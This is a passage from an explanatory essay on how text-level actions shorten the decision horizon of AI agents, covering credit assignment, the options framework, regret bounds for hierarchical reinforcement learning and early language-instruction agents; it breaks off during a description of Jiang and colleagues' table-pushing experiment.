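# Language-level actions and the decision horizon of AI agents

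## Steps, choices and delayed rewards

A language-level action is a step that an AI agent takes by writing text, such as an instruction, a plan, a short program or a command to a software tool. Earlier agents mostly took far smaller steps, one key press or mouse movement at a time, and needed thousands of them before they found out whether they had succeeded. Agents built on large language models can now complete long tasks that those earlier agents could not. One explanation is that acting through text leaves them with far fewer choices that matter. How far this is true depends on what counts as a step and on how much the model had learned before the task began.

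### Reward at the end of a long task

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, is in a *state*, such as a chess position or the contents of a web page, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, written π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. One complete attempt is an *episode*, and the number of time steps in it is the *horizon*. A time step can be a key press, a word or a whole program, so a horizon is meaningful only when the unit is stated. The smallest action the environment accepts, such as one key press, is a *primitive action*.

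Learning means adjusting the policy to raise the expected *return*,

$$R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_{t+1},$$

where r is the reward and γ, the discount factor, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, used this standard set-up to train agents on web pages. They added two assumptions that fit most office chores: reward arrives only at the end of the episode, and only a small fraction of possible episodes earns it. Under those assumptions a long horizon makes learning expensive in two ways.

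Exploration can take many attempts before an agent finds a rewarded sequence of actions. Suppose the agent has ten actions at each step and only one sequence of H steps succeeds. Random play finds that sequence once in 10^H attempts on average, and the agent learns almost nothing from the others because they all get the same failing score. Liu and colleagues encountered this problem even on short tasks. Their baseline agent copied ten human demonstrations of each task and then learned by trial and error. One task required ticking five to twelve checkboxes on a small page, which took up to 13 steps. The agent succeeded in 0% of test episodes and tended to press "Submit" before it had ticked all the boxes.

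To address this, the team extracted "workflows" from the demonstrations, such as clicking an email title, clicking "Forward", typing an address and clicking "Send". A workflow rules out most of the wrong actions at each step, though it does not tell the agent which email to click. With workflows, success on the checkbox task rose to 84%, and the team reported that sample efficiency improved more than 100-fold over plain imitation. The agent still scored 0% on a 12-step task that required it to act on every matching social-media post.

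Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later reward, and it begins once an attempt has succeeded. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, criticized the usual method in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). In his example, a model tries a mathematics problem a hundred times, and three attempts reach the right answer. Training then makes every word in those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns the model took along the way. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw" because a minute of work yields one bit of information, which is spread evenly over the whole attempt.

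### What a language model does in one turn

Language models generate text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a large share of the web, including code. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and co-author of several standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, told Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder) — Reasoning, RLHF, & plan for 2027 AGI* (2024) that a pretrained model can generate text that looks like any page on the web and can also assign a probability to each piece of text.

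For an agent, those probabilities work as a *prior*, meaning knowledge of which actions are plausible before any learning on the task. When the model has written the first half of a command that opens a file, it puts most of the probability on names of files it has just seen in the folder and almost none on the millions of other strings it could write. An agent trained from scratch has no such preference and would have to learn by trial and error that files have names.

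One complete output of a language-model agent is a *turn*. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes an episode as

$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T),$$

where o₀ is the task, each a is one turn by the model and each later o is the environment's reply. A turn might be a final answer, or it might be a *tool call*, a piece of text in a fixed format that the surrounding software recognises and executes. The reply (search results, an error message, the output of a test) joins the history that the model reads before its next turn. Each turn is itself a string of tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs:

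$$\pi(a_t \mid h_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{L_t} \pi(a_{t,i} \mid h_t, a_{t,<i}),$$

with h standing for the history so far and L for the number of tokens in the turn. In this formulation only the last token of the last turn earns the reward. Every token before it gets zero.

A single turn can trigger many primitive actions. In *OSWorld* (2024), a test of agents on ordinary desktop software, the agent acts by writing Python code that moves the mouse and presses keys. The code can include loops, so a line or two can press a key five hundred times. A turn can also contain long stretches of text that have no direct effect on the environment. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) separates the reasoning tokens in each response from the tokens that act. It shows that GRPO, a common training method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task, gives every token in an episode the same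 score, whether the token is part of the reasoning or the action.

Researchers therefore define an action in different ways. If each token is an action, a single answer to a mathematics problem is an episode thousands of steps long. If the whole response is the action, the same answer becomes what *SeeUPO* (2026) describes as a contextual bandit, a problem in which the agent makes one choice, receives its reward and stops. *Stratagem* (2026) argues for treating whole responses as actions because it is hard to spread one final reward over thousands of tokens and because meaningful units of reasoning span many tokens. *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (2026) instead measures an agent's horizon as the total number of tokens it generates, because that total determines the running cost.

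### A repair in thirty turns

Suppose a billing program lists January invoices in the wrong place, and an agent has to fix the bug. The agent takes 30 turns of 200 tokens each, or 6,000 tokens in all. At about four characters per token, a person typing the same text would press roughly 24,000 keys. Most of the turns are routine, such as listing a folder, opening a file, reading an error message or running a test.

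Perhaps three of the turns involve a *consequential choice*, one where a plausible alternative would have changed the outcome. At turn 6, the agent decides that the fault is in the code that reads dates, though the code that displays the list was also a reasonable suspect. At turn 14, it fixes the date reader itself instead of adding a special case for January. At turn 27, it runs all the tests, not just the one that had been failing, and discovers that its change has broken the export to spreadsheets while there is still time to fix it.

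| Count | In the repair | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions (key presses) | about 24,000 | How long is the task for an agent that works the keyboard directly? |
| Tokens | 6,000 | How much text must the model generate, and at what cost? |
| Turns | 30 | How often can the agent learn something new from the environment? |
| Consequential choices | about 3 | How many decisions must the agent get right that it could plausibly get wrong? |

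The four numbers can change independently. If the agent thinks at twice the length before each tool call, tokens double to 12,000 while turns stay at 30. If it combines several small commands into one script, turns fall but there are still three decisions. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) formalizes this point for agents that learn by copying recorded runs. A training budget of K tokens covers however many decision steps fit inside it. Not counting the environment's replies, a budget of 3,000 tokens would cover 15 turns of the invoice repair, but only three turns of a run with 1,000-token turns.

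The unit also changes how much the reward is discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99 and each turn as a time step, a reward of 1 at the end of the repair is worth 0.74 at the first turn. If each key press is a time step, the same reward is worth about 10⁻¹⁰⁵ at the start, which is effectively zero. An engineer can remove the discounting by setting the factor to 1, but the undiscounted reward then reaches all 24,000 presses and credit assignment gets no easier.

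Three of the counts need only a log file. The number of consequential choices is harder to get, because it concerns things that did not happen. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, sets out what a direct test requires. To learn whether turn 14 mattered, one restores the files and the agent's memory to their condition just before that turn, substitutes a different action, lets the run continue, and compares the average results:

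$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{run with the actual action}) - R(\text{run with the alternative})\right].$$

How much an action matters depends on the alternative it is compared with. The edit at turn 14 might matter a great deal compared with a special case for January, but it would not matter at all compared with the same edit using different variable names. So "about three" holds only for a particular list of plausible alternatives, and a different list could give two or seven. Zhang also proves that a record of text, actions and outcomes is sometimes not enough to determine even whether an action helped or hurt.

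### The argument and its opponents

In its strongest form, the argument is that the difficulty of learning a task depends mostly on the number of uncertain choices between the start and the reward, not on the number of time steps. Pretraining has already settled nearly all the steps, so a model that has decided to open the date reader needs no trial and error to spell the command. One turn can also hold a whole program, so a single decision can produce hundreds of primitive actions. For learning purposes, the invoice repair then involves only about three decisions. If each has four plausible options and only one combination works, guessing at random among them succeeds once in 64 attempts, provided the routine turns go through. For an agent with no prior, even a keyboard with two keys allows 2^24,000 different sequences of 24,000 presses, and that number is more than 7,000 digits long. Many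 of those sequences might fix the program, but random typing will not find one.

Longer steps alone would not do this, because choosing a 200-token turn at random from all possible strings is no more likely to produce a given turn than choosing its 200 tokens at random one by one. The argument also depends on the prior, and the people who come closest to making it tend to include only the longer steps or only the prior.

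Schulman comes closest to the half about horizons. He suggested to Patel in 2024 that people probably use the same mental machinery to plan for next month and for the next century, and that they don't need a discount factor that covers the whole span, because "using language, you can describe all of these different timescales". He thought the same might be true of models, but this was a tentative conjecture. He also expected long tasks to be more expensive to train for, and thought that models would need practice on whole projects, since most of their training data at that time consisted of single steps.

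Karpathy explains the failure of early computer-using agents by their lack of priors, without reference to the length of a step. His project at OpenAI was part of Universe, a mid-2010s effort to let agents operate games and websites through the screen, keyboard and mouse. He told Patel that the attempt came "way too early". An agent that presses keys and clicks at random gets rewards too rarely to learn, and in his words "you're going to burn a forest computing" before it gets anywhere. He said the agent lacked the representations that come from pretraining a language model, and noted that people who build computer-using agents today start with one.

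The record partly supports his view. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) trained agents by imitation and reinforcement learning to complete small web tasks, and reported that the gap between agents and humans "remains large". A member of the team behind ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in 2025, traced the product back to that work. Its computer-use part had the codename "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*. Both projects aimed to build agents that use computers, but ChatGPT agent started from a pretrained model. It also benefited from eight years of better hardware and larger networks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pretraining.

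Shunyu Yao, who built some of the first agents on pretrained language models, tells much the same history in *The Second Half* (2025). OpenAI turned games and then the web into training environments and made great progress on particular games, but never came close to solving web navigation. Yao thinks the missing piece was priors, which may matter more than the learning algorithm or the environment. But he also describes a case in which having fewer choices was not enough, even with a language model. In 2019 he trained an agent on top of GPT-2, an early language model, to play text adventures, where the actions are already short phrases such as "open chest 3 with key 1". It still needed millions of steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not carry over to the next.

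Yao thinks the difference came from letting the agent reason in words before it acted, even though reasoning enlarges the set of possible actions. He illustrates the puzzle with two boxes, one of which holds a million dollars, so a random pick is worth $500,000 on average. Adding an unlimited number of empty boxes reduces that average to zero. Thoughts are like the empty boxes because they change nothing in the outside world, yet agents that think do better. Yao's explanation is that pretraining has already made the empty boxes familiar, so opening some of them helps the agent choose the full one, though he apologises for not being able to make complete sense of it. If he is right, the number of available actions can grow without limit while the task gets easier, and success depends almost entirely on the prior.

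Others doubt that the prior is a good foundation. Patel raised a view with Karpathy that Patel associated with Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. On this view, animals make sense of the world without language or labels, so an AI should be able to look at a computer screen and work out what is going on from scratch. Karpathy answered that animals do not start from scratch. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes because the ability evolved, and he regards pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. Patel objected that animals inherit a way of learning from evolution, not knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed and said that knowledge from pretraining may even hold agents back when they have to go beyond what is on the internet.

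*General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (2025) turns that worry into a hypothesis. A model that only has to predict the next token can rely on correlations between tokens and never learn the method that produced them, and later reinforcement learning may not be able to correct this. The paper's precedent is Go, where AlphaGo, which began from human games, ended up weaker than AlphaZero, which learned from scratch. But Go is well suited to learning from scratch because one side wins every game of self-play, so the learner always gets a signal, whereas Karpathy's key-mashing agent almost never got one. The hypothesis is about how good an agent can eventually become, and much less about whether it can begin to learn at all.

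Language-level actions could help most with credit assignment, but so far they have helped least there. Zhang's survey of 69 papers up to July 2026 treats credit assignment as the core bottleneck in training language models by reinforcement learning, and one that gets harder as models move from answering questions to acting over many turns. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, far more than in the invoice repair. When a failed run gets a single score, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct calls after it. Only three choices may matter in the invoice repair, but a learner that cannot tell which three has to spread its update over all 6,000 tokens.

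## Options: actions that last many steps

Researchers were replacing many small choices with a few large ones long before agents acted through text. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) formalized the idea in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, and most later theory builds on their version. They called an action that lasts many steps an *option* and defined it so that an agent can choose among options just as it chooses among key presses.

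An option has three parts, which they write ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the starting condition, the set of states in which the agent may begin the option. π is the policy the agent follows while the option lasts. β is the stopping rule, where β(s) is the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches state s. Their example is opening a door. The option can start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. "Run the tests" in the invoice repair has the same three parts, and so does an instruction in plain language to a robot or a game character.

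A single key press is also an option, one that always ends after one step, so an agent can keep long and short options in one list. The stopping rule may also depend on what has happened since the option began. An option that times out after 50 steps needs this, because the current state does not show how many steps have passed.

### When actions take different amounts of time

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning, every action takes one time step, and the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Options can last many steps. Sutton and colleagues proved that an MDP with any fixed set of options is a *semi-Markov decision process* (SMDP), an existing mathematical model for actions of varying length. An SMDP is defined by the expected reward during each action and the probabilities of where and when the action ends, given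 the state in which it starts. In an MDP, an option's policy and stopping rule determine both. Methods for planning and learning in SMDPs therefore work for options without new theory.

The central equation changes in one place. The *value* of a state, V*(s), is the expected return from that state if the agent acts as well as possible. For primitive actions it satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V^*(s')\right],$$

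where s′ is the next state. With a set of options 𝒪 it becomes

$$V^*_{\mathcal{O}}(s) = \max_{o} \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} + \gamma^{k} V^*_{\mathcal{O}}(s_{t+k})\right],$$

where k is the number of steps that option o lasts, which can vary from one run to the next. The factor γᵏ keeps the accounting honest. With γ = 0.9, whatever follows a twenty-step option counts for 0.12 of its face value, exactly as it would after twenty separate steps, so the agent gains nothing by bundling a slow route into one action.

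### A corridor and four rooms

Suppose an agent can step left or right in a corridor of 13 cells, numbered 0 to 12. Entering cell 12 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. *Value iteration*, a standard planning method, sets every value to zero and then recalculates each cell's value from the current values of the cells its actions lead to. One pass over all the cells is a *sweep*. With single steps, the first sweep corrects only cell 11, which is next to the reward, and the second corrects cell 10. Cell 0 gets its correct value, 0.9¹¹ or about 0.31, on the twelfth sweep.

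Now suppose the corridor has doors at cells 4 and 8, and two options replace the single steps: walking right to the next door or the end of the corridor, and walking left in the same way. The walk from cell 8 to the end takes four steps, so the first sweep gives cell 8 a value of 0.9³, or 0.73. The second sweep gives cell 4 a value of 0.9⁴ × 0.73, or 0.48. The third gives cell 0 a value of 0.9⁴ × 0.48, which is 0.31 again.

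| Sweeps | Correct cells with single steps | Correct cells with walks to a door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 8 to 11 |
| 2 | 10 and 11 | 4 to 11 |
| 3 | 9 to 11 | all |
| 12 | all | all |

The amount of computation saved depends on the number of available actions as well as the length of the walks. Planning with single steps takes 12 cells × 2 actions × 12 sweeps, or 288 evaluations. Planning with the two walks takes 72, and planning with both the steps and the walks takes 144. Adding ten useless options to the steps and walks raises the total to 504, which is more than planning without options requires. Sutton and colleagues warned that options used indiscriminately can slow planning down, and that even good ones may do so if the initial values are too optimistic. The calculation also assumes that someone already knows where each walk ends and how long it takes.

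They ran the same comparison on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each step moved the agent in the intended direction two times in three and otherwise in a random other direction. Each room had two options, one for each exit, that took the agent there from anywhere in the room. With the goal in a hallway, planning with these eight options found an optimal policy for every cell in two sweeps. After two sweeps of planning with single steps, most cells still had a value of zero.

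With the goal moved to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not reliably solve the task, since they only deliver the agent to hallways. After single steps were added back, values spread outward from the goal one cell at a time for the first two sweeps, until they reached a hallway, and then spread room by room. By the fourth sweep the values were close to correct everywhere.

Sutton and colleagues also tested agents that had no model and learned by trial and error. Hallway options got them to the goal much faster, even in the first episode. When the goal was inside a room, though, the agent that had only hallway options ended up performing worse than the others, because it ran between hallways until it reached the goal by chance.

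### How much learning time options save

Sweeps cost computer time, whereas a learning agent pays in attempts. Theorists measure that price by *regret*, the reward the best policy would have collected minus the reward the learner collected while it was learning. Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, produced the first regret analysis for options. Their algorithm keeps a range of models of the environment that fit its experience so far, and acts as if the most favourable one were true. They compared the upper limit on its regret with the limit for the same kind of algorithm using primitive actions. Up to constants, the ratio is at most

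$$\frac{D_{\mathcal{O}}\sqrt{S} + T_{\max}}{D\sqrt{S}}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{T}}.$$

S is the number of states, and T_max is the longest an option can last. D is the *diameter*, the average time the best policy needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, and D_𝒪 is the same quantity for an agent restricted to options. The agent makes n decisions over T primitive steps, so an option lasts T/n steps on average. If options of ten steps leave the diameter almost unchanged, and T_max is much smaller than D√S, the ratio is about √(1/10), or 0.32.

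The formula assumes that the options do not rule out the best policy, that there are no more options than primitive actions, and that each option ends within a maximum time. The last assumption fails for options that can revisit a state before they stop, and the guarantee for such options eventually becomes worse than the one for primitive actions. Fruit and Lazaric left open whether options really have this weakness or whether it comes only from their proof.

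They worked the formula through for a square grid, w cells on a side, with four options that each walk in one direction for up to m steps and may stop after any of them. The ratio is then roughly

$$\left(1 + \frac{2m^2}{w}\right)\sqrt{\frac{2}{m+1}}.$$

On a grid 400 cells wide, walks of up to 10 steps lower it to 0.64, while walks of up to 50 steps raise it to 2.7. Short walks save few decisions, and long ones overshoot. The best maximum length grows with the square root of the grid's width. In simulations, the measured regret also fell as the walks got longer, reached a minimum, and then rose until options were worse than single steps.

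The freedom to stop early is essential. If each option always walks exactly m steps, the agent can still reach the target as fast as before, so the best policy is still available. But it may be unable to reach a neighboring cell until the environment resets it to a random place. The diameter grows by a factor of 1 + m², and Fruit and Lazaric found no value of m that satisfies their condition for an improvement.

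Drappo, Metelli and Restelli (2023), in *An Option-Dependent Analysis of Regret Minimization Algorithms in Finite-Horizon Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, moved the analysis to episodes of a fixed length H, which is closer to how people train agents on tasks. For options that all last τ̄ steps, the regret after K episodes is at most

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{H}{\bar\tau}\,\sqrt{S\,|\mathcal{O}|\,K}\,\left(\bar\tau + \sqrt{S}\,H\right)\right),$$

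where |𝒪| is the number of options and Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. The fraction H/τ̄ is the number of decisions in one episode. Drappo and colleagues attribute the benefit of hierarchy to this shorter planning horizon. An episode of 1,000 steps with options of 10 steps has 100 decisions, and the largest term in the limit falls tenfold. When options vary in length, the number of decisions is approximately H divided by the average length, and the variation itself adds only a smaller term.

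The tenfold figure is probably too high. Drappo, Restelli and Metelli (2024), in *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning*, designed a better algorithm for the same setting, with a regret of at most Õ(H√(S|𝒪|Kd)), where d is the average number of decisions per episode. If the options are the primitive actions, the main term of this limit matches the best result known to be possible. In the same example, the limit falls by a factor of √10, about 3.2, when there are as many options as primitive actions. Because regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, the agent would need about a tenth as many episodes to reach the same average regret. The two limits differ because the 2023 analysis was looser, as Drappo and colleagues acknowledged when they published it.

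All these results assume a finite set of states and a learner that is given options whose policies it does not have to learn. They show how much a good set of options helps the learner, but little about how hard it is to get one.

### What a fixed set rules out

An agent that can also use every primitive action loses nothing in principle, since it can ignore the longer options. An agent restricted to 𝒪 can achieve at most V*_𝒪, which may be less than V*. Sutton and colleagues could guarantee that a plan made with accurate models of the options will achieve its predicted value, but this guarantee applies only to V*_𝒪, not to V*.

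Fruit and Lazaric's analysis shows how this loss behaves over time. Restricting the agent adds the term

$$T\left(\rho^* - \rho^*_{\mathcal{O}}\right)$$

to the regret, where ρ* is the best possible average reward per step and ρ*_𝒪 is the best that the options allow. This term grows in proportion to time, while the cost of learning grows only with its square root. If the options cost the agent 1% of the best average reward, then after a million steps it has lost 10,000 steps' worth of reward, and it will go on losing at the same rate however well it learns to choose among them. A restricted set can therefore be the right choice for a short training run and the wrong one for a long run.

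One remedy is to let the agent abandon an option before it finishes. In Sutton and colleagues' method, the agent compares the value of continuing the option with the value of choosing again from the current state, and switches if choosing again is worth more. They proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as the original. The agent still commits to only a few long options, but it has to check at every step whether to continue the current one.

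### Where options come from

Early researchers often built options by hand, as Sutton and colleagues did for the four rooms. Others had agents look for subgoals, such as states they often pass through on successful attempts, or states that link two densely connected regions, as a doorway does. The agents then learn a policy for reaching each subgoal, which requires additional training.

Drappo and colleagues put a figure on the price in 2023. Their second algorithm receives only the starting conditions and stopping rules. It spends the first part of training learning each option's policy, then freezes them and learns to choose among them. Its regret grows as K to the power 2/3, faster than the square root that a flat learner achieves (one that works with primitive actions throughout), so the flat learner wins in the end. The hierarchical learner can be ahead until K reaches roughly

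$$\frac{H^2 S^2 |\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{16}\,|\mathcal{O}|^2},$$

where |𝒜| is the number of primitive actions and α is the size of each option's sub-problem as a fraction of the whole task, in states, actions and length. Halving α raises this limit 65,536-fold. The comparison ignores constants, so nobody should read a real number of episodes from it. Even so, it suggests that learning options from scratch pays off when each of them covers a small corner of the task.

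The 2024 algorithm learns both levels in turns. It trains the policy that chooses among options while the options stay fixed, then trains the options while that policy stays fixed, and doubles the number of episodes in each round. Its regret grows with the square root of K, like a flat learner's. Divided by the lowest regret any flat learner can guarantee, it comes to at most

$$C^L\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{O}|\,d}{|\mathcal{A}|\,H}} + C^H\sqrt{|\mathcal{O}|\,\alpha^3},$$

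where α is now the length of the longest option divided by H. For a 1,000-step episode with four primitive actions and four options of ten steps each, this is 0.32 C^L + 0.002 C^H. The hierarchical learner has the better guarantee if the two coefficients are close to 1, and loses it if C^L reaches 4.

Those coefficients are the weak point because they could be enormous in a large environment. They measure how far the states the learner visits during training differ from the states the best policy would visit, and they grow as the rarest state becomes harder to reach. Drappo and colleagues do not know whether the coefficients reflect a real difficulty or come only from their method of proof.

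Both algorithms also require the best way to carry out an option in isolation to be the best way within the whole task. This is true for a taxi, whose best route between two points does not depend on the passenger, but not for the invoice repair, where the quickest fix to the date reader breaks the export to spreadsheets.

Options can also be extracted from recordings of an agent that can already do the task. Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) did this in *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* for Minecraft and for Craftax, a simpler two-dimensional game in the same style. Their method first divides a recording into skills, such as gathering wood or mining stone, by grouping stretches that look alike. It then runs a text-compression algorithm over the sequence of skills, replacing each recurring pair with a new, higher-level skill. The method needs only the images and an upper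 limit on the number of skills, not the key presses or rewards.

But the 500 Minecraft recordings came from a pretrained agent that could already collect stone, and the Craftax recordings came from a planner with hand-written rules about the game. So the options summarised skills that the agent and the planner already had. Harvey and colleagues report that the resulting hierarchies made later reinforcement learning faster and steadier, but they call this a proof of concept.

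Compression also helps explain when options are useful. In *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama (2024) studied fixed skills in predictable environments with rare rewards. They found, in theory and in experiments, that skills help less when a task's solutions are harder to compress. Solutions that repeat the same routines are easier to compress, and an agent that learns those routines can reuse them.

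### Does hierarchy help by shortening the task or by improving exploration?

The regret bounds suggest that options help by reducing the number of decisions, but experiments suggest that they help mostly by improving exploration. In the corridor, an agent that steps left or right at random needs 156 steps on average to get from cell 0 to the reward. An agent that chooses at random between the two walks needs 12 choices on average, which take at most 48 steps. Neither agent has learned anything yet, so the difference comes entirely from how far each one travels before choosing again.

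Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, used small grid worlds to investigate where the gains from options came from. According to Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, the earlier study identified exploration as a key benefit, but one that depended on specially designed options and a great deal of prior knowledge of the task. Most of the other gains came from *experience replay*, in which an agent stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. An agent without options performed as well once it also had experience replay.

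Nachum and colleagues asked the same question about much harder tasks and newer methods. Their agent was a simulated four-legged robot whose primitive actions were forces on its joints. In one task it had to walk to the end of a U-shaped corridor, in another push a block out of its way, and in two more push a small block to a target. Agents without hierarchy made almost no progress in 10 million training steps. In the best hierarchical agent, a high-level policy set a new goal position every ten steps and a low-level policy tried to reach it.

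A high-level action of this kind lasts longer than a joint force and has a meaning, such as "go over there". Either difference might make rewards easier to learn from or make random trial and error more productive. Nachum and colleagues tested these possibilities separately by changing one part of the agent at a time.

They first tested the effect of duration, setting the number of steps each high-level action covered separately for training and for gathering experience. In training, actions longer than one step were crucial for the U-shaped corridor and for pushing the block aside, but lengthening them further did not clearly help. Longer actions while gathering experience helped on three of the four tasks. Even with one-step actions in that phase, the hierarchical agent often made progress that the flat agents never did, so duration could not explain the whole gap between them.

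Next they trained a flat "shadow" agent on the experience that the hierarchical agent had collected. If hierarchy made learning itself easier, the shadow agent should have performed worse. It matched the hierarchical agent on every task except the U-shaped corridor, provided it learned from *multi-step rewards*, which add up the rewards over several steps before each update. Three steps worked best. They also gave flat agents two exploration methods modelled on hierarchy, and these agents became competitive with the hierarchical ones while collecting their own experience.

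The shadow experiment is partly compatible with the argument about horizons. Multi-step rewards carry a reward back three steps per update instead of one, much as the walks in the corridor carried values back four cells per sweep. Nachum and colleagues showed that a flat agent can get most of this benefit without long actions, and that a modest number of steps is enough. Drappo and colleagues' limits on regret, by contrast, keep falling as options get longer, provided the best policy stays available.

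The theory and the experiments may also conflict less than they seem to. A regret bound covers all reward lost while learning, including reward lost to exploration, so it cannot separate the two explanations. Fruit and Lazaric themselves attributed the gain in their grid to how options change exploration, because options did not change the number of states or choices. Drappo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that fewer decisions allow a "faster and wider exploration" as well as a shorter planning horizon. Li and colleagues also reported theoretical results linking the benefit of skills to exploration.

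The two explanations predict different results when an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. The agent cannot explore, so hierarchy could help only by making training easier. The shadow agent was close to this situation, and hierarchy kept a clear advantage on one of four tasks. This is weak evidence about agents that learn from recordings of much longer tasks, because each high-level action lasted only ten steps and all four tasks used the same robot.

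The robot experiments also relied on prior knowledge. To keep the comparison clean, Nachum and colleagues expressed the goals as positions on the floor, which they knew would suit tasks about moving around. They point out that hierarchical agents can do well on these tasks without that help. Still, a robot explores far better by trying random positions than by trying random joint forces, and in this experiment its designers had chosen to use positions.

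## Language instructions as actions before pretrained agents

Positions on a floor work well as high-level actions for a walking robot, but they suit few other tasks. Between 2015 and 2020, several research groups tried language instructions instead. In most of their systems, a *planner* chooses an instruction, such as "put the red ball to the left of the blue ball", and a *controller* turns it into primitive actions.

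Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, described the advantages of language instructions over other kinds of high-level action. Writing high-level actions by hand takes expertise in each new task. Agents that have to learn long actions from the final reward alone can end up with a hierarchy that collapses into a single action. Language can express almost any goal, and its words recombine, so a controller that has learned "red" and "left of" may be able to carry out a new instruction that uses them.

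Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that one sentence can describe many states. "A red ball in front of a blue cube" fits countless arrangements of a table, while a goal given as exact positions fits only one. People can also read the planner's choices and see where it went wrong. Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, made choices readable in this way by building an agent for Minecraft games that could use its earlier skills only by describing them in human language.

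### Text games and named subtasks

Text games need no controller, because the game itself carries out whatever sentence the player picks. He, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, trained agents on two of them. "Saving John" offers at most four sentences at a time, and "Machine of Death" at most nine. Their network learned the *Q-value* of each sentence, which is the expected return from choosing it now and acting as well as possible afterwards. One half of the network turned the story text into a list of numbers, h_s, the other half did the same for the candidate sentence, h_a, and the Q-value was their inner product:

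$$Q(s,a) = h_s \cdot h_a.$$

Networks for video games usually had one output per action, so they needed a fixed list of actions. This network could score any sentence, including a new one.

The team scored each ending of "Machine of Death" by hand, from −20 to 30, and gave a small penalty for each step. The agent averaged 11.2, against 5.2 for the best standard Q-network and about −8 for random play. Eight human players averaged −5.5 on their first attempts and 16.0 once they had experience. After two people reworded the actions, the trained agent still scored 10.5. The standard networks also kept roughly their old scores, so this kind of generalization did not depend on the new design.

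Two hundred training episodes of "Saving John" produced about 3,000 choices, or about 15 per story. The horizon is that short because everything between two choices happens inside the game. Jiang and colleagues compared such games to a high-level policy whose low-level policies are already perfect. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) still describes the design as a prominent technique for text games, mainly because it can handle large and changing sets of actions.

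In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) trained a controller to follow plans written by people. Each plan, called a *sketch*, is a short list of named subtasks for one task. The sketches for making planks and making sticks, for example, both begin with "get wood". The learner gets no definition of "get wood" and no reward for completing it. It gets only the information that the name stands for the same behavior in both tasks. It trains one small policy for each name. Each policy runs until it chooses a special stop action, and then the policy for the next name on the list takes over. In Sutton and colleagues' terms, each policy is an option that can start anywhere.

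Credit assignment needed care because the same small policy served many tasks with different rewards. The learner kept a separate estimate of expected return for each task and compared each attempt with the estimate for its own task. When it used a single constant instead, the agents reached less than half the performance after 3 million episodes. Training also began with tasks with short sketches and moved to longer ones only when the agent had nearly mastered the short ones. On the hardest tasks, with four or five consecutive subtasks, an untrained agent working alone essentially never found the reward.

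The main test was a two-dimensional crafting game modelled on Minecraft. Agents with a separate policy for each subtask in the sketch completed 89% of tasks. A single network that read the whole sketch as an input completed 49%, so the sketches helped much less without separate policies. Andreas and colleagues then held out two tasks of four subtasks each from training. Given the sketches for these tasks, the agent with separate policies succeeded 77% of the time without further training, against 1% for the single network. In a last test they hid the sketches, and a new planner that searched for the right order of subtasks by trial and error succeeded 76% of the time.

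In this method, "get wood" is only a label, and any other symbol would have worked as well. Shu and colleagues' agent used real descriptions, and the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that the agent learned more efficiently than a flat policy. But Jiang and colleagues argued that its instructions were too few and too uniform for language to have an advantage over numbering them.

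### A controller that learns from its accidents

Jiang and colleagues tested that advantage directly on a simulated table with up to five objects. In the basic version, the objects are five balls of different colors, and a primitive action pushes one ball in one of eight directions, which gives 40 possible actions. When the agent sees only an image, it picks one of 100 grid points and one of the eight directions, which gives 800 possible actions.

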